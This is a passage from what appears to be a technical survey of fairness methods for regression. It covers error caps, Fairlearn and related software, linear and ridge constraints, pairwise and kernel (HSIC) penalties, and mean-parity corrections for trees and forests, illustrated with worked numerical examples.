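Here W_Y is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' responses, the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. W_f is the same distance for the predictions, and it is 0 under demographic parity. The group means in the example are 10 apart, so W_Y is at least 10 and, under parity, the two losses add up to at least 50. No model that satisfies parity can meet a common cap below 25, however good its features are.

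### Experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested only their separate method for demographic parity, so the little evidence on caps in regression comes from later work.

Diana and colleagues fitted linear models to predict violent crime in 1,594 American communities, grouped by their largest racial group. The unconstrained model had an MSE of 0.005 for mostly white communities and did worst for mostly black ones. The paper gives the MSE for mostly black communities as 0.3, probably a misprint for 0.03, since 0.3 would mean a typical error of more than half the scale. The minimax model reduced the largest group error to just under 0.02. Three groups had nearly equal errors, and the error for mostly white communities was only slightly lower. The error for mostly white communities therefore rose several times over, even though the model had the group labels as features. All these errors were measured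 on the training data.

Their other regression dataset, which has no obvious fairness issue, records bicycle hire in Seoul over 8,760 hours, with the seasons as groups. Compared with the minimax model, the equal-error model raised the errors for winter and autumn and did not lower them for spring or summer. With a quarter of the data held out, errors on new data were almost the same as in training, but each season has over 2,000 hours, far more than many minorities have people in a dataset. Equalising errors did worse in a classification test on American arrest records, where it raised every group's error rate to between 0.38 and 0.39, while the minimax model's largest group error rate was about 0.325.

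Chi and colleagues included bounded group loss in a comparison with their own method, which trains neural networks whose internal features reveal as little as possible about the group once the response is known. They measured accuracy disparity, the absolute difference between two groups' MSEs. On five datasets, with ten random seeds each, their networks reduced the disparity most. Bounded group loss also reduced it, but less. Their networks had the best trade-off between disparity and R² on four of the datasets, while on law school data the disparity fell only with a large loss of accuracy.

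This is a weak argument against caps. A cap limits each group's error and isn't meant to minimise the difference between groups, and a model with losses of 4 and 25 may be the best one available for both. A smaller difference with a lower R² could also mean only that predictions got worse for the better-served group. Two of the five datasets also have yes-or-no responses, which the experiment treated as numbers. A more useful test would set caps in advance and count how often each method meets them on new data.

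### Software

The open-source Python package Fairlearn implements the game. According to its *Mitigation* guide for an earlier version, bounded group loss is the only constraint it supports for regression. The user supplies a regression method that accepts weights, a squared or absolute loss, and one cap for all groups. Setting a separate cap for each group would need only a little custom code, because each round is just a weighted regression.

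Even a reasonably small cap can leave the groups with very different losses, although the guide remarks that under one "the losses of all groups are very similar". If the model uses the distinguishing feature and the groups have noise of 4 and 25, the smallest feasible cap is 25 and the losses are still 4 and 25.

Fairlearn's losses also clip values to a range that the user sets. In the guide's example, the true value is 0.9 and the prediction is 1.3. The squared loss is 0.16 with a range of 0 to 2, but 0.01 with a range of 0 to 1. A range that is too narrow can therefore hide large errors and make a cap look satisfied when it isn't.

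By default, Fairlearn randomly draws a fitted model for each row of data, so repeated calls can give different answers unless the user fixes the random seed. The fitted object stores all the models and their probabilities, so the user can compute the average prediction instead. AIF360, another open-source toolkit, documents its version of the exponentiated-gradient method only for labels of 0 or 1. For regression, it has a grid search over multipliers that returns one fixed model.

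SAP's *FairMLRegression*, part of a commercial database product, applies the cap to gradient-boosted trees. By default, it leaves the protected attribute out of the model, which can make a cap harder to meet, as the single-constant example showed. Both *FairMLRegression* and Fairlearn stop after at most 50 rounds by default, and neither has a documented check for infeasible caps like the one in the original algorithm, so the user has to compute each group's loss on held-out data and compare it with the cap.

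## Adding a fairness penalty or constraint to a linear model

Error caps do not limit the gap between the groups' predictions. To narrow that gap, an analyst can add a constraint, which limits the disparity, or a penalty, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the disparity. In linear models, most of these methods work with averages and correlations rather than whole distributions, so several have exact solutions.

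### Equal means and balanced residuals

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study linear regression under such constraints. They constrained either the average prediction or the average residual. A linear model predicts f(x) = xᵀβ, so a group's average prediction is its average feature vector times β. With two groups, either condition is therefore one linear equation in the coefficients:

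dᵀβ = c

Here d is the difference between the groups' average features. For equal means c is 0, and for balanced residuals c is the difference between the groups' average responses. Least squares under one linear equation has an exact solution. If β̂ is the ordinary least squares fit,

β = β̂ − (XᵀX)⁻¹d · (dᵀβ̂ − c) / (dᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹d)

The term dᵀβ̂ − c is how far the ordinary fit misses the target, and (XᵀX)⁻¹d spreads the correction over the coefficients so that the squared error rises as little as possible. If the group label is itself a feature, the ordinary fit already has balanced residuals, because least squares makes them average zero in each group.

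Equalising the group means can raise the error far more when the model may not use the group label. In the running example, shifting each group separately equalises the means at an MSE of 152. Suppose instead that the only input to a linear model is the original prediction p, so that f = a + bp. The gap is then 20b, and the only way to close it is to set b to 0 and predict 45 for everybody, which has an MSE of 467. A model with many features can close the gap without predicting the same value for everybody, but it still cannot use the combination of features that separates the group averages.

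A constraint on the means also treats the whole gap as unfair. Ogura and Takeda (2020) object that explanatory features such as experience may justify part of it. Calders and colleagues address this with propensity scores, which give the probability that a person belongs to a particular group, given their explanatory features. They sort people into five strata by this score and equalise the means within each stratum.

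Stratifying only works if each stratum contains members of both groups. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* (Johnson, Foster and Stine, 2016) tests it on about 6,500 wine ratings, with colour as the protected attribute. Johnson, Foster and Stine added a point to the ratings of 70% of the white wines in the training data, which raised the gap between white and red from 0.24 to 0.94. The chemical measurements identified the colour so well that most strata were nearly all red or all white, and the stratified model still had a gap of 0.79.

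### Legitimate and suspect features

Johnson and colleagues ask the analyst to judge each feature instead. A feature is legitimate if the groups differ on it for benign reasons, and suspect if the difference comes from social restrictions or advantages. In both cases the analyst first fits a regression that includes the attribute s, centred so that its average is 0:

Y = β₀ + βₛs + βₓx + error

Including s prevents the coefficient on x from absorbing the group effect, the distortion that arises when an analyst simply deletes the attribute. The two kinds of feature then enter the prediction differently:

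- legitimate: f = β₀ + βₓx
- suspect: f = β₀ + βₓ(x − x̂(s)), where x̂(s) is the part of x that a linear regression on s predicts

With only suspect features, the prediction has zero correlation with s. For two groups, that is the same as mean parity.

Their worked example has 1,000 borrowers, and education is the only feature besides the group. The table gives the predicted default rates.

| | Low education, group 1 | Low education, group 2 | High education, group 1 | High education, group 2 | Gap in group averages |
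|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 450 | 150 | 100 | 300 | |
| Attribute used | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 25 points |
| Attribute deleted | 47.5% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 17 points |
| Education legitimate | 45.5% | 45.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 15 points |
| Education suspect | 39% | 53.5% | 9% | 23.5% | 0 |

Treating education as suspect closes the gap, but group 2 now has the higher predicted default rate at each level of education, although its members actually defaulted less often. This happens because the model compares each person with their own group's average. A high level of education counts for less in group 2, where two thirds of people have it, than in group 1, where only 18% do.

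Johnson and colleagues accept such predictions only if the difference in education results from structural disadvantage. They compare the adjustment to university admissions that judge test scores against the average in an applicant's region. They also criticise earlier work for checking group averages but not the effects on individuals. An analyst who imposes equal means should print a table like this one, because borrowers in group 2 will ask how the adjustment affects them.

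An analyst can use both kinds of feature in one model and remove the group component only from the suspect ones. The same method works on a purchased model if the analyst treats its output as another suspect feature and refits.

### Limiting the share of variance that the attribute explains

Zero correlation is often stricter than a user needs. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, let the user choose a level between no restriction and zero correlation. They first regress every feature on the attributes and keep the residuals u, which are uncorrelated with s. The model is then

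f = sᵀα + uᵀβ

The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The constraint limits the attributes' share of the total:

R² = αᵀVₛα / (αᵀVₛα + βᵀVᵤβ) ≤ r

where Vₛ and Vᵤ are the covariance matrices of s and u. With a single attribute, R² is the squared correlation between the prediction and the attribute. The definition also covers several attributes at once, and numeric ones such as age.

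In the running example, the group averages are 10 either side of 45, so the variance between groups is 100. The average variance within groups is 225, so the attribute accounts for 100/325, or 31%, of the total variance. Halving the gap between the group averages cuts the variance between groups to 25 and the attribute's share to 25/250, or 10%.

But a share of 10% does not guarantee a gap of 10. An analyst could leave the gap at 20 and double each prediction's distance from its group's average. The variance within groups would then be 900 and the share 100/1,000, again 10%. This model would predict badly, with an MSE of 187 compared with 77 for halving the gap, but the best model under the constraint generally also increases the spread within groups a little. Anyone who cares about the gap in pounds or dollars therefore needs to check it directly.

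The same effect makes the problem non-convex. Suppose s and u each have variance 1. The coefficients (α, β) = (1, 3) and (1, −3) both give a share of 10%, but their average, (1, 0), gives 100%. Komiyama and colleagues get round this with a convex problem that has the same solution. It minimises the larger of two expressions:

αᵀVₛα + βᵀVᵤβ − 2(qₛᵀα + qᵤᵀβ)

αᵀVₛα / r − 2(qₛᵀα + qᵤᵀβ)

Here qₛ and qᵤ are the covariances of s and u with the response. The first expression is the MSE minus a constant, and it is the larger of the two exactly when the predictor is within the limit. Otherwise, the second expression is larger and acts as a penalty. Both are convex, so a standard solver can find the minimum.

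### The ridge version

Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, reach the same limit more simply. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients by adding their squared size to the loss. Their method shrinks only the coefficients on the attributes:

minimise over α, β: ‖y − Sα − Uβ‖² + λ‖α‖²

where S and U hold the values of s and u for everyone in the data. Because S and U are uncorrelated, the solution splits into two formulas:

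α = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹Sᵀy and β = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀy

Only α depends on λ. The analyst fits the model as follows.

1. Regress each feature on the attributes and keep the residuals U.
2. Compute β, which stays fixed from here on.
3. Compute α with λ = 0, and stop if the attributes' share is already at most r.
4. Otherwise raise λ until αᵀVₛα = r/(1 − r) × βᵀVᵤβ.

The left side of the last equation falls steadily as λ grows, so a one-dimensional search finds the required λ. In the running example with r = 10%, if the differences within groups stay the same, the variance between groups must be 225 × 0.1/0.9 = 25, which means a gap of 10. If s is −1 in one group and 1 in the other, α = 80/(8 + λ). Here α must equal 5, so λ = 8.

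Because β is fixed, tightening the limit changes only the attributes' coefficients, which makes the model easier to explain. Under the constraint of Komiyama and colleagues, the other coefficients change too. As Scutari and colleagues loosened the limit in a simulated example, these coefficients first rose above their ordinary values and later fell back.

Scutari and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, some with yes-or-no responses, in 50 runs of 10-fold cross-validation. The ridge version predicted better on all five whenever r was above 0, though by a negligible margin on two. It also had lower training error on several datasets, which should be impossible because the ridge solution respects the same limit, so an exact solver for the other problem would do at least as well. Scutari and colleagues point to nearly redundant attributes, which violate the assumptions behind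 the convex problem. The result is therefore evidence about numerical reliability more than about the constraint itself.

They also found a flaw in the original experiments, where Komiyama and colleagues used ridge regression to remove the attributes from the features. This leaves some correlation between the two. In the simulated example, it distorted the attributes' share by 3 to 5% at strict limits and by up to 16% at r = 0.10. Ordinary least squares avoids the problem.

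Another comparison used a model fit to the original features, with a limit on the covariance between its prediction and each attribute. At a limit of zero, the model dropped every feature and predicted a constant, as the one-input model did above. Removing the attribute's effect from the features first keeps the information that does not depend on the group, but the model then needs the attribute for every new person.

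*fairml* (2023) describes an R package with a production-grade implementation of the ridge method. The package also covers generalised linear models, such as the Poisson regressions that insurers use for claim counts. For these models, the limit applies to deviance, a measure of misfit that replaces squared error.

### What these constraints leave out

Scutari and colleagues describe r = 0 as demographic parity, but it guarantees only zero correlation. After the shift of the two means, the predictions in the running example have zero correlation with the group and a KS distance of 0.25. A linear model can produce such differences whenever the features vary more in one group than in the other, because the variance of xᵀβ in a group depends on that group's own covariance matrix. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models* (2025) treats this structural bias separately from bias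 in the means. (Kernel penalties, the subject of the next section, can detect it.)

Scutari and colleagues also propose a linear version of separation. They regress the prediction on the response and the attribute, and limit the attribute's share of the fitted variance. They argue that this share also goes to zero as λ grows, but this is not true when the groups' responses differ. In the running example, the share is 2% at first and 27% once the means are equal. At the same recorded salary, group B's predictions are about 5 higher before the shift and about 15 lower after it. The share reaches zero at a gap of roughly 15, and any further correction raises it again. An analyst who wants separation should therefore measure it directly rather than just increase the penalty.

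### Penalties on pairs of people

Berk and colleagues compare individuals across groups. Their penalties use every cross-group pair, with person i from one group and person j from the other, and a weight d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that is larger when the two responses are closer. The individual form squares each difference before averaging:

P_ind = (1 / n₁n₂) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

The group form averages first and squares the result:

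P_group = [ (1 / n₁n₂) Σᵢ Σⱼ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)) ]²

In the group form, differences can cancel out, so a model that favours one group in some pairs can offset this by favouring the other group in other pairs. In the individual form, every difference adds to the penalty. For yes-or-no responses, a hybrid form allows cancellation only among pairs with the same response.

If every pair has weight 1, the group form is the squared mean gap, because the average difference over all pairs equals the difference between the averages. It therefore penalizes unequal means, and in the running example it equals 20² = 400. With this weight, the individual form equals the squared gap plus the variance within each group, or 400 + 125 + 325 = 850. Shifting the means until they match lowers the group form to 0 but the individual form only to 450. Reducing the individual form further requires shrinking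 the differences within the groups.

For numeric responses, Berk and colleagues standardise the data and use d = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). A pair of people with the same response gets a weight of 1, and a pair three standard deviations apart gets almost 0. This weighting brings the penalty closer to separation than to parity, and it can be used even though each response may occur only once. In the running example, the weighted average difference between the groups is about 9 instead of 20. Equalising the means would change it to about 11 in the other direction.

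The penalties are small for a perfect predictor, but usually not zero. In the individual form, a pair whose responses are one standard deviation apart adds 0.37 to the sum even if both predictions are exactly right. A constant predictor always has a penalty of zero, because every difference f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ) is zero whatever the weights. In all of Berk and colleagues' datasets, the fitted models therefore approach the best constant predictor as the penalty weight grows. A low penalty is not evidence of a good model unless the error is also reported.

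Both forms are convex in the coefficients of a linear model, so standard solvers can handle them. The objective is

MSE + λ × penalty + γ‖β‖

where λ is the penalty weight and the last term is ordinary regularisation against overfitting.

### The price of fairness

The size of these penalties depends on the dataset, which makes raw trade-off curves hard to compare. Berk and colleagues therefore define the price of fairness. For a share k between 0 and 1,

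PoF(k) = (lowest MSE with a penalty of at most k × P₀) / (MSE of the unconstrained model)

where P₀ is the unconstrained model's penalty. A price of 1.2 means that the error rises by 20%. In the running example, suppose the analyst can only shift the groups and the penalty is the squared gap. Halving the gap leaves a quarter of the penalty, so PoF(¼) = 77/52 = 1.48. Closing it entirely gives PoF(0) = 152/52 = 2.92.

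The ratio depends heavily on the original model's accuracy. If the unconstrained MSE were 500, the same correction would still add 100, and the ratio would be only 1.2. A low ratio can therefore mean that the original model was poor. Berk and colleagues note that linear models do poorly on some of their datasets.

Only two of the six datasets in Berk and colleagues' study have numeric responses. The crime data has 227 communities in the minority group, and the sentencing data has 5,969 prison sentences, 385 of them in the smaller gender group. The other four datasets have yes-or-no responses, such as loan default, and use logistic regression. All results come from 10-fold cross-validation. To keep the computation stable, Berk and colleagues drew only twice as many random pairs as there are members of the smaller group, which for the crime data is 454 pairs out of about 400,000. They report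 that adding more pairs did not substantially improve the trade-off curves.

The increase in prediction error varied widely across datasets. In the two regression datasets, error rose only mildly for prison sentences as the limit tightened, but steadily for crime rates. On most datasets, limiting the individual penalty raised error more than limiting the group penalty. For defendants' reoffending and loan defaults, a small reduction in the individual penalty barely raised error, but further reductions raised it sharply.

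Fitting a separate model to each group barely improved the trade-off on most datasets, and sometimes made it worse. In theory separate models can only help, since the analyst could always use the same model for both groups. But they overfit more easily, so cross-validation chose a larger γ for them, which removed most of the advantage. This finding concerns linear and logistic models on these six datasets, and does not show that the attribute is useless at prediction time. In the running example, which is a simple case, using the attribute lowers the MSE under equal means from 467 to 152.

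### Why a weight does not state the disparity

Suppose the analyst moves both groups in the running example a share t of the way to the common mean of 45. Each prediction moves by 10t, which adds 100t² to the MSE, and the gap shrinks to 20(1 − t). With a penalty of w times the squared gap, the analyst minimises

100t² + 400w(1 − t)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 4w/(1 + 4w), so the remaining gap is 20/(1 + 4w).

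| Weight w | Share moved t | Remaining gap | MSE | Attribute's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 10 | 77 | 10% |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 5 | 108 | 2.7% |
| 9/4 | 0.90 | 2 | 133 | 0.4% |
| 19/4 | 0.95 | 1 | 142 | 0.1% |

No finite penalty weight closes the gap completely, but a constraint can. A constraint also sets the largest allowed gap in advance, and "a gap of at most 10" means the same thing on every dataset. In this example, that constraint gives the same model as a weight of 1/4, but the analyst has to solve the problem to find the matching weight.

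A weight of 1/4 leaves other gaps on other data. If the gap had been 40 at the start, it would leave 20. If one group were only 10% of the population, it would leave 5.3, because moving a small group adds little to the overall error. In general, with a starting gap D and a share p of people in one group, the remaining gap is

D × p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + w)

The effect of a penalty weight also depends on whether the software minimises the sum or the mean of the squared errors. With the sum over the eight people, a weight of 1/4 leaves a gap of 17.8. A rule requiring every insurer to use the same penalty weight would therefore not produce equal disparities.

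More complicated penalties have no such formula. Scutari and colleagues tried to tune the penalty weight in an earlier method, which penalises another measure of dependence, to match chosen limits on the attribute's share of variance. They could not match the limits exactly because the relation between the weight and the share was so strongly nonlinear.

A penalty can also change what the model estimates. Without one, the target under squared error is the conditional mean. In the running example, a penalty weight of 1/4 moves the target 5 above that mean for group A and 5 below it for group B, however much data the analyst collects. Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, considers problems with finitely many possible decisions and proves that, under mild conditions, a penalty leaves the best decision unchanged only if minimising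 the penalty alone would lead to the same decision. Penalties for bounded group loss and multicalibration meet this condition, but those for demographic parity do not.

If the software offers only a penalty, the analyst can still aim for a stated disparity:

1. Choose the target in meaningful units, such as a gap of 5,000 in predicted salary.
2. Fit the model for a range of weights, say 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and choose γ anew for each one. Berk and colleagues found that the best γ rises with the penalty weight.
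3. Measure the gap and the MSE for each weight by cross-validation.
4. Take the two neighbouring weights on either side of the target and keep halving the interval between them. On the training data a larger weight never increases the penalty, so the search cannot go far wrong.
5. Measure both quantities once more on data that played no part in the search.

Constraints need the final check too, because they hold exactly only on the training data. If the test set has 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 within each group, the measured gap has a standard error of about 2.1, which is too large to distinguish a true gap of 1 from 0.

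## Kernel penalties on the dependence between prediction and group

The linear methods control averages and correlations. Kernels can extend them by making the model nonlinear and by letting the penalty detect group differences other than a gap in the means. A method can use one extension without the other. Fair kernel regression, for example, fits a nonlinear model but still controls only the means.

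### Measuring dependence with kernels

A kernel k(u, v) measures how similar two values are. It turns each value into a list of features, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The linear kernel uv has one feature, the value itself. The kernel uv + u²v² has two, the value and its square. The Gaussian kernel is

k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 when the values are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. Its feature list is infinitely long, but the formula gives the result directly, so nobody has to write the list out.

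The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of the prediction and every feature of the attribute. For n people,

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K_f H K_S H)

The matrix K_f holds the kernel value for each pair of predictions, and K_S does the same for the attribute. H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. (Some versions, such as the one that Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, use, divide by (n − 1)² instead, which matters only in small samples.)

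With linear kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance between prediction and attribute. If we code the groups in the running example as 0 and 1, the covariance is ¼ × 20 = 5, so HSIC is 25. After the shift that equalises the means, HSIC is 0, although the variances are still 125 and 325.

The kernel uv + u²v² on the predictions does detect the difference in spread. After the shift, the average squared prediction is 2,150 in group A and 2,350 in group B. The covariance between the squared prediction and the group code is ¼ × 200 = 50, so HSIC is 50² = 2,500. A Gaussian kernel also detects every other difference in shape. Li and colleagues note that with Gaussian kernels on both variables, the population HSIC is 0 only if prediction and group are independent, which is demographic parity.

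### The closed form

Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, add HSIC to ridge regression. In the linear version, the predictions are f = Xw, where X holds the centred features, S holds the centred attributes and y is the centred response. With linear kernels the penalty is (1/n²)‖SᵀXw‖², so the objective is

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖² + (μ/n²)‖SᵀXw‖²

Here λ controls ordinary shrinkage and μ is the penalty weight. All three terms are quadratic in w. Setting the derivative to zero therefore gives a system of linear equations, with the solution

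w = (XᵀX + λI + (μ/n²) XᵀSSᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

With μ = 0, this is ordinary ridge regression. For two groups, the penalty is a constant times the squared mean gap, so it works like the gap penalty in the previous section. In the running example, a weight of 32 halves the gap if λ is 0 and the analyst can only shift the groups.

The nonlinear version follows the same steps.

1. Replace X by the feature lists of a kernel, such as a Gaussian kernel on education and experience. Let K be the centred matrix of kernel values between people.
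2. Write the weights as a combination of the training points. A standard result, the representer theorem, guarantees that the best solution has this form. The predictions become f = Kα, with one coefficient in α for each person.
3. Substitute this into the objective, which becomes ‖y − Kα‖² + λαᵀKα + (μ/n²) αᵀK K_S Kα, where K_S is now the centred kernel matrix of the attributes.
4. Set the derivative to zero and solve:

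α = (K + λI + (μ/n²) K_S K)⁻¹ y

The prediction for a new person is the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by the kernel value between that person and the corresponding training point. *Fair Kernel Learning* prints the last product in the formula as K K_S, but the derivation requires K_S K, and the paper's proof of a bound on the coefficients uses that order. The two products generally differ, so the order matters when programming the method.

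### Several attributes at once

The attributes enter the formula only through K_S, which compares people pair by pair, so the formula is the same whether the comparison uses gender alone or gender, race and age together. Pérez-Suay and colleagues contrast this with an earlier penalty for classifiers, which was based on a simplified estimate of mutual information and could handle only one attribute.

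The choice of kernel on the attributes still matters. Suppose the average prediction is 50 for younger women and older men, and 40 for older women and younger men, with all four groups the same size. Women and men both average 45, and so do younger and older people, so a linear kernel on the two attributes gives a penalty of 0. A Gaussian kernel on the pair detects the difference between the four groups, because its features include combinations of gender and age.

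### What the closed form cannot detect

The closed form exists because the kernel on the prediction is linear, which makes the penalty quadratic. With a linear kernel, the penalty compares only average predictions, however elaborate the kernels on the features and attributes are. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the same mean income for women and men but a larger variance for one gender. The top tenth of predicted earners could then all be of that gender.

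A Gaussian kernel on the prediction would penalise this difference, but the solution would no longer have a closed form. The unknown predictions appear inside exponentials, so setting the derivative to zero doesn't give linear equations. The penalty also isn't convex, since it is bounded and a bounded convex function must be constant. A numerical search can still reduce it but may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

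| Kernel on prediction | Kernel on attribute | A population penalty of 0 means | Closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | No correlation with any attribute | Yes |
| Linear | Gaussian | Mean parity | Yes |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Demographic parity | No |

With two groups, the first two rows coincide. An alternative that also detects general dependence, maximal correlation, is the subject of the next section.

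### Sensitivity to width and scale

A Gaussian kernel on the prediction detects differences between the groups' predictions mainly at the scale of its width. The table gives HSIC with this kernel for the running example, before and after the shift of the means, with groups coded 0 and 1.

| Width σ (thousands) | HSIC before | HSIC after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 100% |
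| 10 | 0.0167 | 0.0062 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.0182 | 0.0026 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.00002 | 0.7% |

With a width of 1, only identical predictions count as similar. The groups share two values both before and after the shift, so the shift appears to have no effect. With a width of 100, the kernel is almost linear, and the shift appears to remove nearly all the dependence. A common rule of thumb sets the width to the median distance between pairs of values, which is 20 here. Even a sensible width gives a number with no obvious meaning, so an auditor should also report the KS distance or the mean gap.

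Li and colleagues point out that the width of the attribute's kernel affects neither the prediction error nor the shrinkage term, so an analyst can lower the penalty by changing the width without making the predictions fairer. With a linear kernel on the prediction and a Gaussian kernel of width 10 on the group codes, HSIC in the running example drops from 25 to 0.25 with the predictions unchanged. Coding the groups −1 and 1 under linear kernels raises it from 25 to 100.

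Their normalised version divides out the attribute's own variation, replacing (1/n²) K_S in the closed form by

(1/n) K_S (K_S + nεI)⁻¹

where ε is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. If the kernel on the attribute is flexible enough, the penalty is then close to the largest amount of variance in the predictions that any function of the attribute can explain. (The argument rests on a link between kernel covariances and regression residuals from *Kernel dimension reduction in regression* (2009).) In the running example this is the variance between the groups, 100, whatever the codes or the width.

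In a simulation with 50 repetitions and 700 training points, the normalised penalty gave a better trade-off between error and dependence than the original, but it still compares only means. Normalising the prediction's side of HSIC too would again lose the closed form.

### The Gaussian-process reading

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any set of points are jointly normal. The kernel supplies their covariances. Kernel ridge regression gives the most probable function once the analyst has combined such a prior distribution with noisy data. Li and colleagues prove that adding the HSIC penalty amounts to changing the prior. At the training points, the covariance matrix K becomes

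(K⁻¹ + δ H K_S H)⁻¹

where δ grows with the penalty weight. Functions whose values vary with the attribute become less probable before the model sees any responses. Suppose that the original prior gives the mean gap in the running example a standard deviation of 20. With groups coded 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 4.9.

The new interpretation lets the analyst attach an uncertainty to each prediction and choose the kernel's many parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed responses. The strength of the fairness penalty should not be chosen this way, because the marginal likelihood is higher when the model fits the recorded responses better, and those responses may be biased. Li and colleagues set the penalty weight by hand in their experiments.

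### Evidence on the penalty

Pérez-Suay and colleagues used two datasets with yes-or-no responses, which they treated as numbers and converted back into classes. They repeated each experiment 25 times. The first dataset records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on 5,000 people, chose the parameters on another 5,000, and tested on 16,281. The kernel version kept the classification error low and made the predictions almost independent of gender, or of gender and race together, as measured by HSIC. It did better when its inputs included the protected attributes.

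The second dataset covers contraceptive use among 1,473 married women in a 1987 Indonesian survey. The study used the wife's education, the husband's education, the number of children and media exposure in turn as the protected attribute. The penalty could reduce dependence to any chosen level, with classification error rising by 2 to 5 percentage points. But the study measured fairness with the same criterion it penalised, so low values show that the optimisation worked without establishing that the groups' distributions match.

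Li and colleagues ran a more informative simulation. The true response does not depend on the protected attribute, but the recorded response contains a bias that does. The table shows results for the Gaussian-process models.

| Model | R² on recorded response | R² on true response | Correlation with attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness step | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Attribute deleted | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
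| Attribute's effect removed from features | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| HSIC penalty, weight 200 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The penalty worsened the model's fit to the recorded data but improved its fit to the true response. With kernel ridge regression, R² on the true response rose from 0.33 to 0.47 at a penalty weight of 20, then fell to 0.32 at 200. Removing the attribute's effect from the features destroyed all useful information, because the true response depended on how the features and the attribute combine. However, the simulation assumes exactly the situation that favours parity.

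On real crime data for 1,993 American communities, the penalty reduced accuracy considerably. The protected attributes were ten measures of racial composition and of income by race. The penalty cut HSIC from 0.050 to 0.0024 but raised the typical error from 0.63 to 0.77 standard deviations of the crime rate, so the share of variation explained fell from roughly 61% to 41%. On both the crime data and the income data, the Gaussian-process version usually gave a better trade-off than kernel ridge regression with the same penalty, and its advantage was larger on the income data.

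### Exact mean parity in kernel regression

If the penalty controls only the groups' mean predictions, the analyst can instead constrain those means to be equal and avoid searching for a penalty weight. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for kernel regression. The constraint is linear in the predictions, so the functions that satisfy it form a subspace. Restricting the fit to that subspace gives a closed-form solution with exact parity on the training data for any number of groups.

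The analyst can also keep a chosen share a of the original gap. The best model is then a weighted average of two fits:

f = (1 − a) × fair fit + a × ordinary fit

Without shrinkage, its MSE is (1 − a)² times the fair fit's MSE plus 1 − (1 − a)² times the ordinary fit's MSE. In the running example, keeping half the gap gives ¼ × 152 + ¾ × 52 = 77, as in the table of penalty weights. Two fits are enough to trace the whole trade-off, while a penalty needs a new fit for every weight. Wei and colleagues tested the penalty of Pérez-Suay and colleagues and found that the useful weights were mostly between 100 and 10,000. A small change in a tuning parameter sometimes changed the loss dramatically and sometimes had almost no effect. With well-chosen weights, the penalty reached nearly the same trade-off as the constraint.

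In linear regression on the crime data, where the response runs from 0 to 1, the constraint still left an average gap of 0.023 on held-out communities. With parity imposed, kernel regression had a test MSE of 0.0332 on the crime data, against 0.0344 for linear regression. On law students' grades, the figures were 0.0093 and 0.0095. These gains from a nonlinear model are small, well within the variation between runs. For the law students, the kernel model's training error was only 0.0050, so it was clearly overfitting.

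### Group means in trees and forests

In *A General Framework for Fair Regression*, Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues (2018) impose the same constraint through a Gaussian process. They add one artificial, noise-free observation that the difference between the groups' average predictions is 0. The method extends to decision trees, which sort people into leaves and predict one value per leaf, because a tree corresponds to a kernel that is 1 for two people in the same leaf and 0 otherwise.

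For a tree, the correction is simple. Let zⱼ be the share of group A that falls in leaf j minus the share of group B, and let yⱼ be the leaf's prediction. The new prediction is

yⱼ − zⱼ · (Σᵢ zᵢyᵢ) / (Σᵢ zᵢ²)

The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, which would double the gap instead of closing it.

Suppose a tree has three leaves.

| Leaf | Share of A | Share of B | zⱼ | Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
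|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 0.2 | 30 | 40 |
| Middle | 40% | 20% | 0.2 | 50 | 60 |
| High | 10% | 50% | −0.4 | 70 | 50 |

The group averages were 42 and 54, and both are now 49. But people in the high leaf now have lower predictions than those in the middle leaf. Because the correction doesn't use anyone's group at prediction time, it applies to everyone in a leaf, including the members of group A in the high leaf. An analyst should therefore inspect the corrected leaves before using them.

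Averaging corrected trees keeps the group means equal, so the method also works for random forests. Fitzsimons and colleagues trained a forest of 20 trees to imitate COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The correction changed the average score from 4.82 for African Americans and 3.26 for everyone else to 4.41 for both, but the two distributions still had quite different shapes. In data on Illinois state employees' salaries, they equalised the means across gender, veteran status and every combination of the two, which raised the root mean squared error by less than 6%, from $12,086 to $12,772.

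### Comparing people with similar responses

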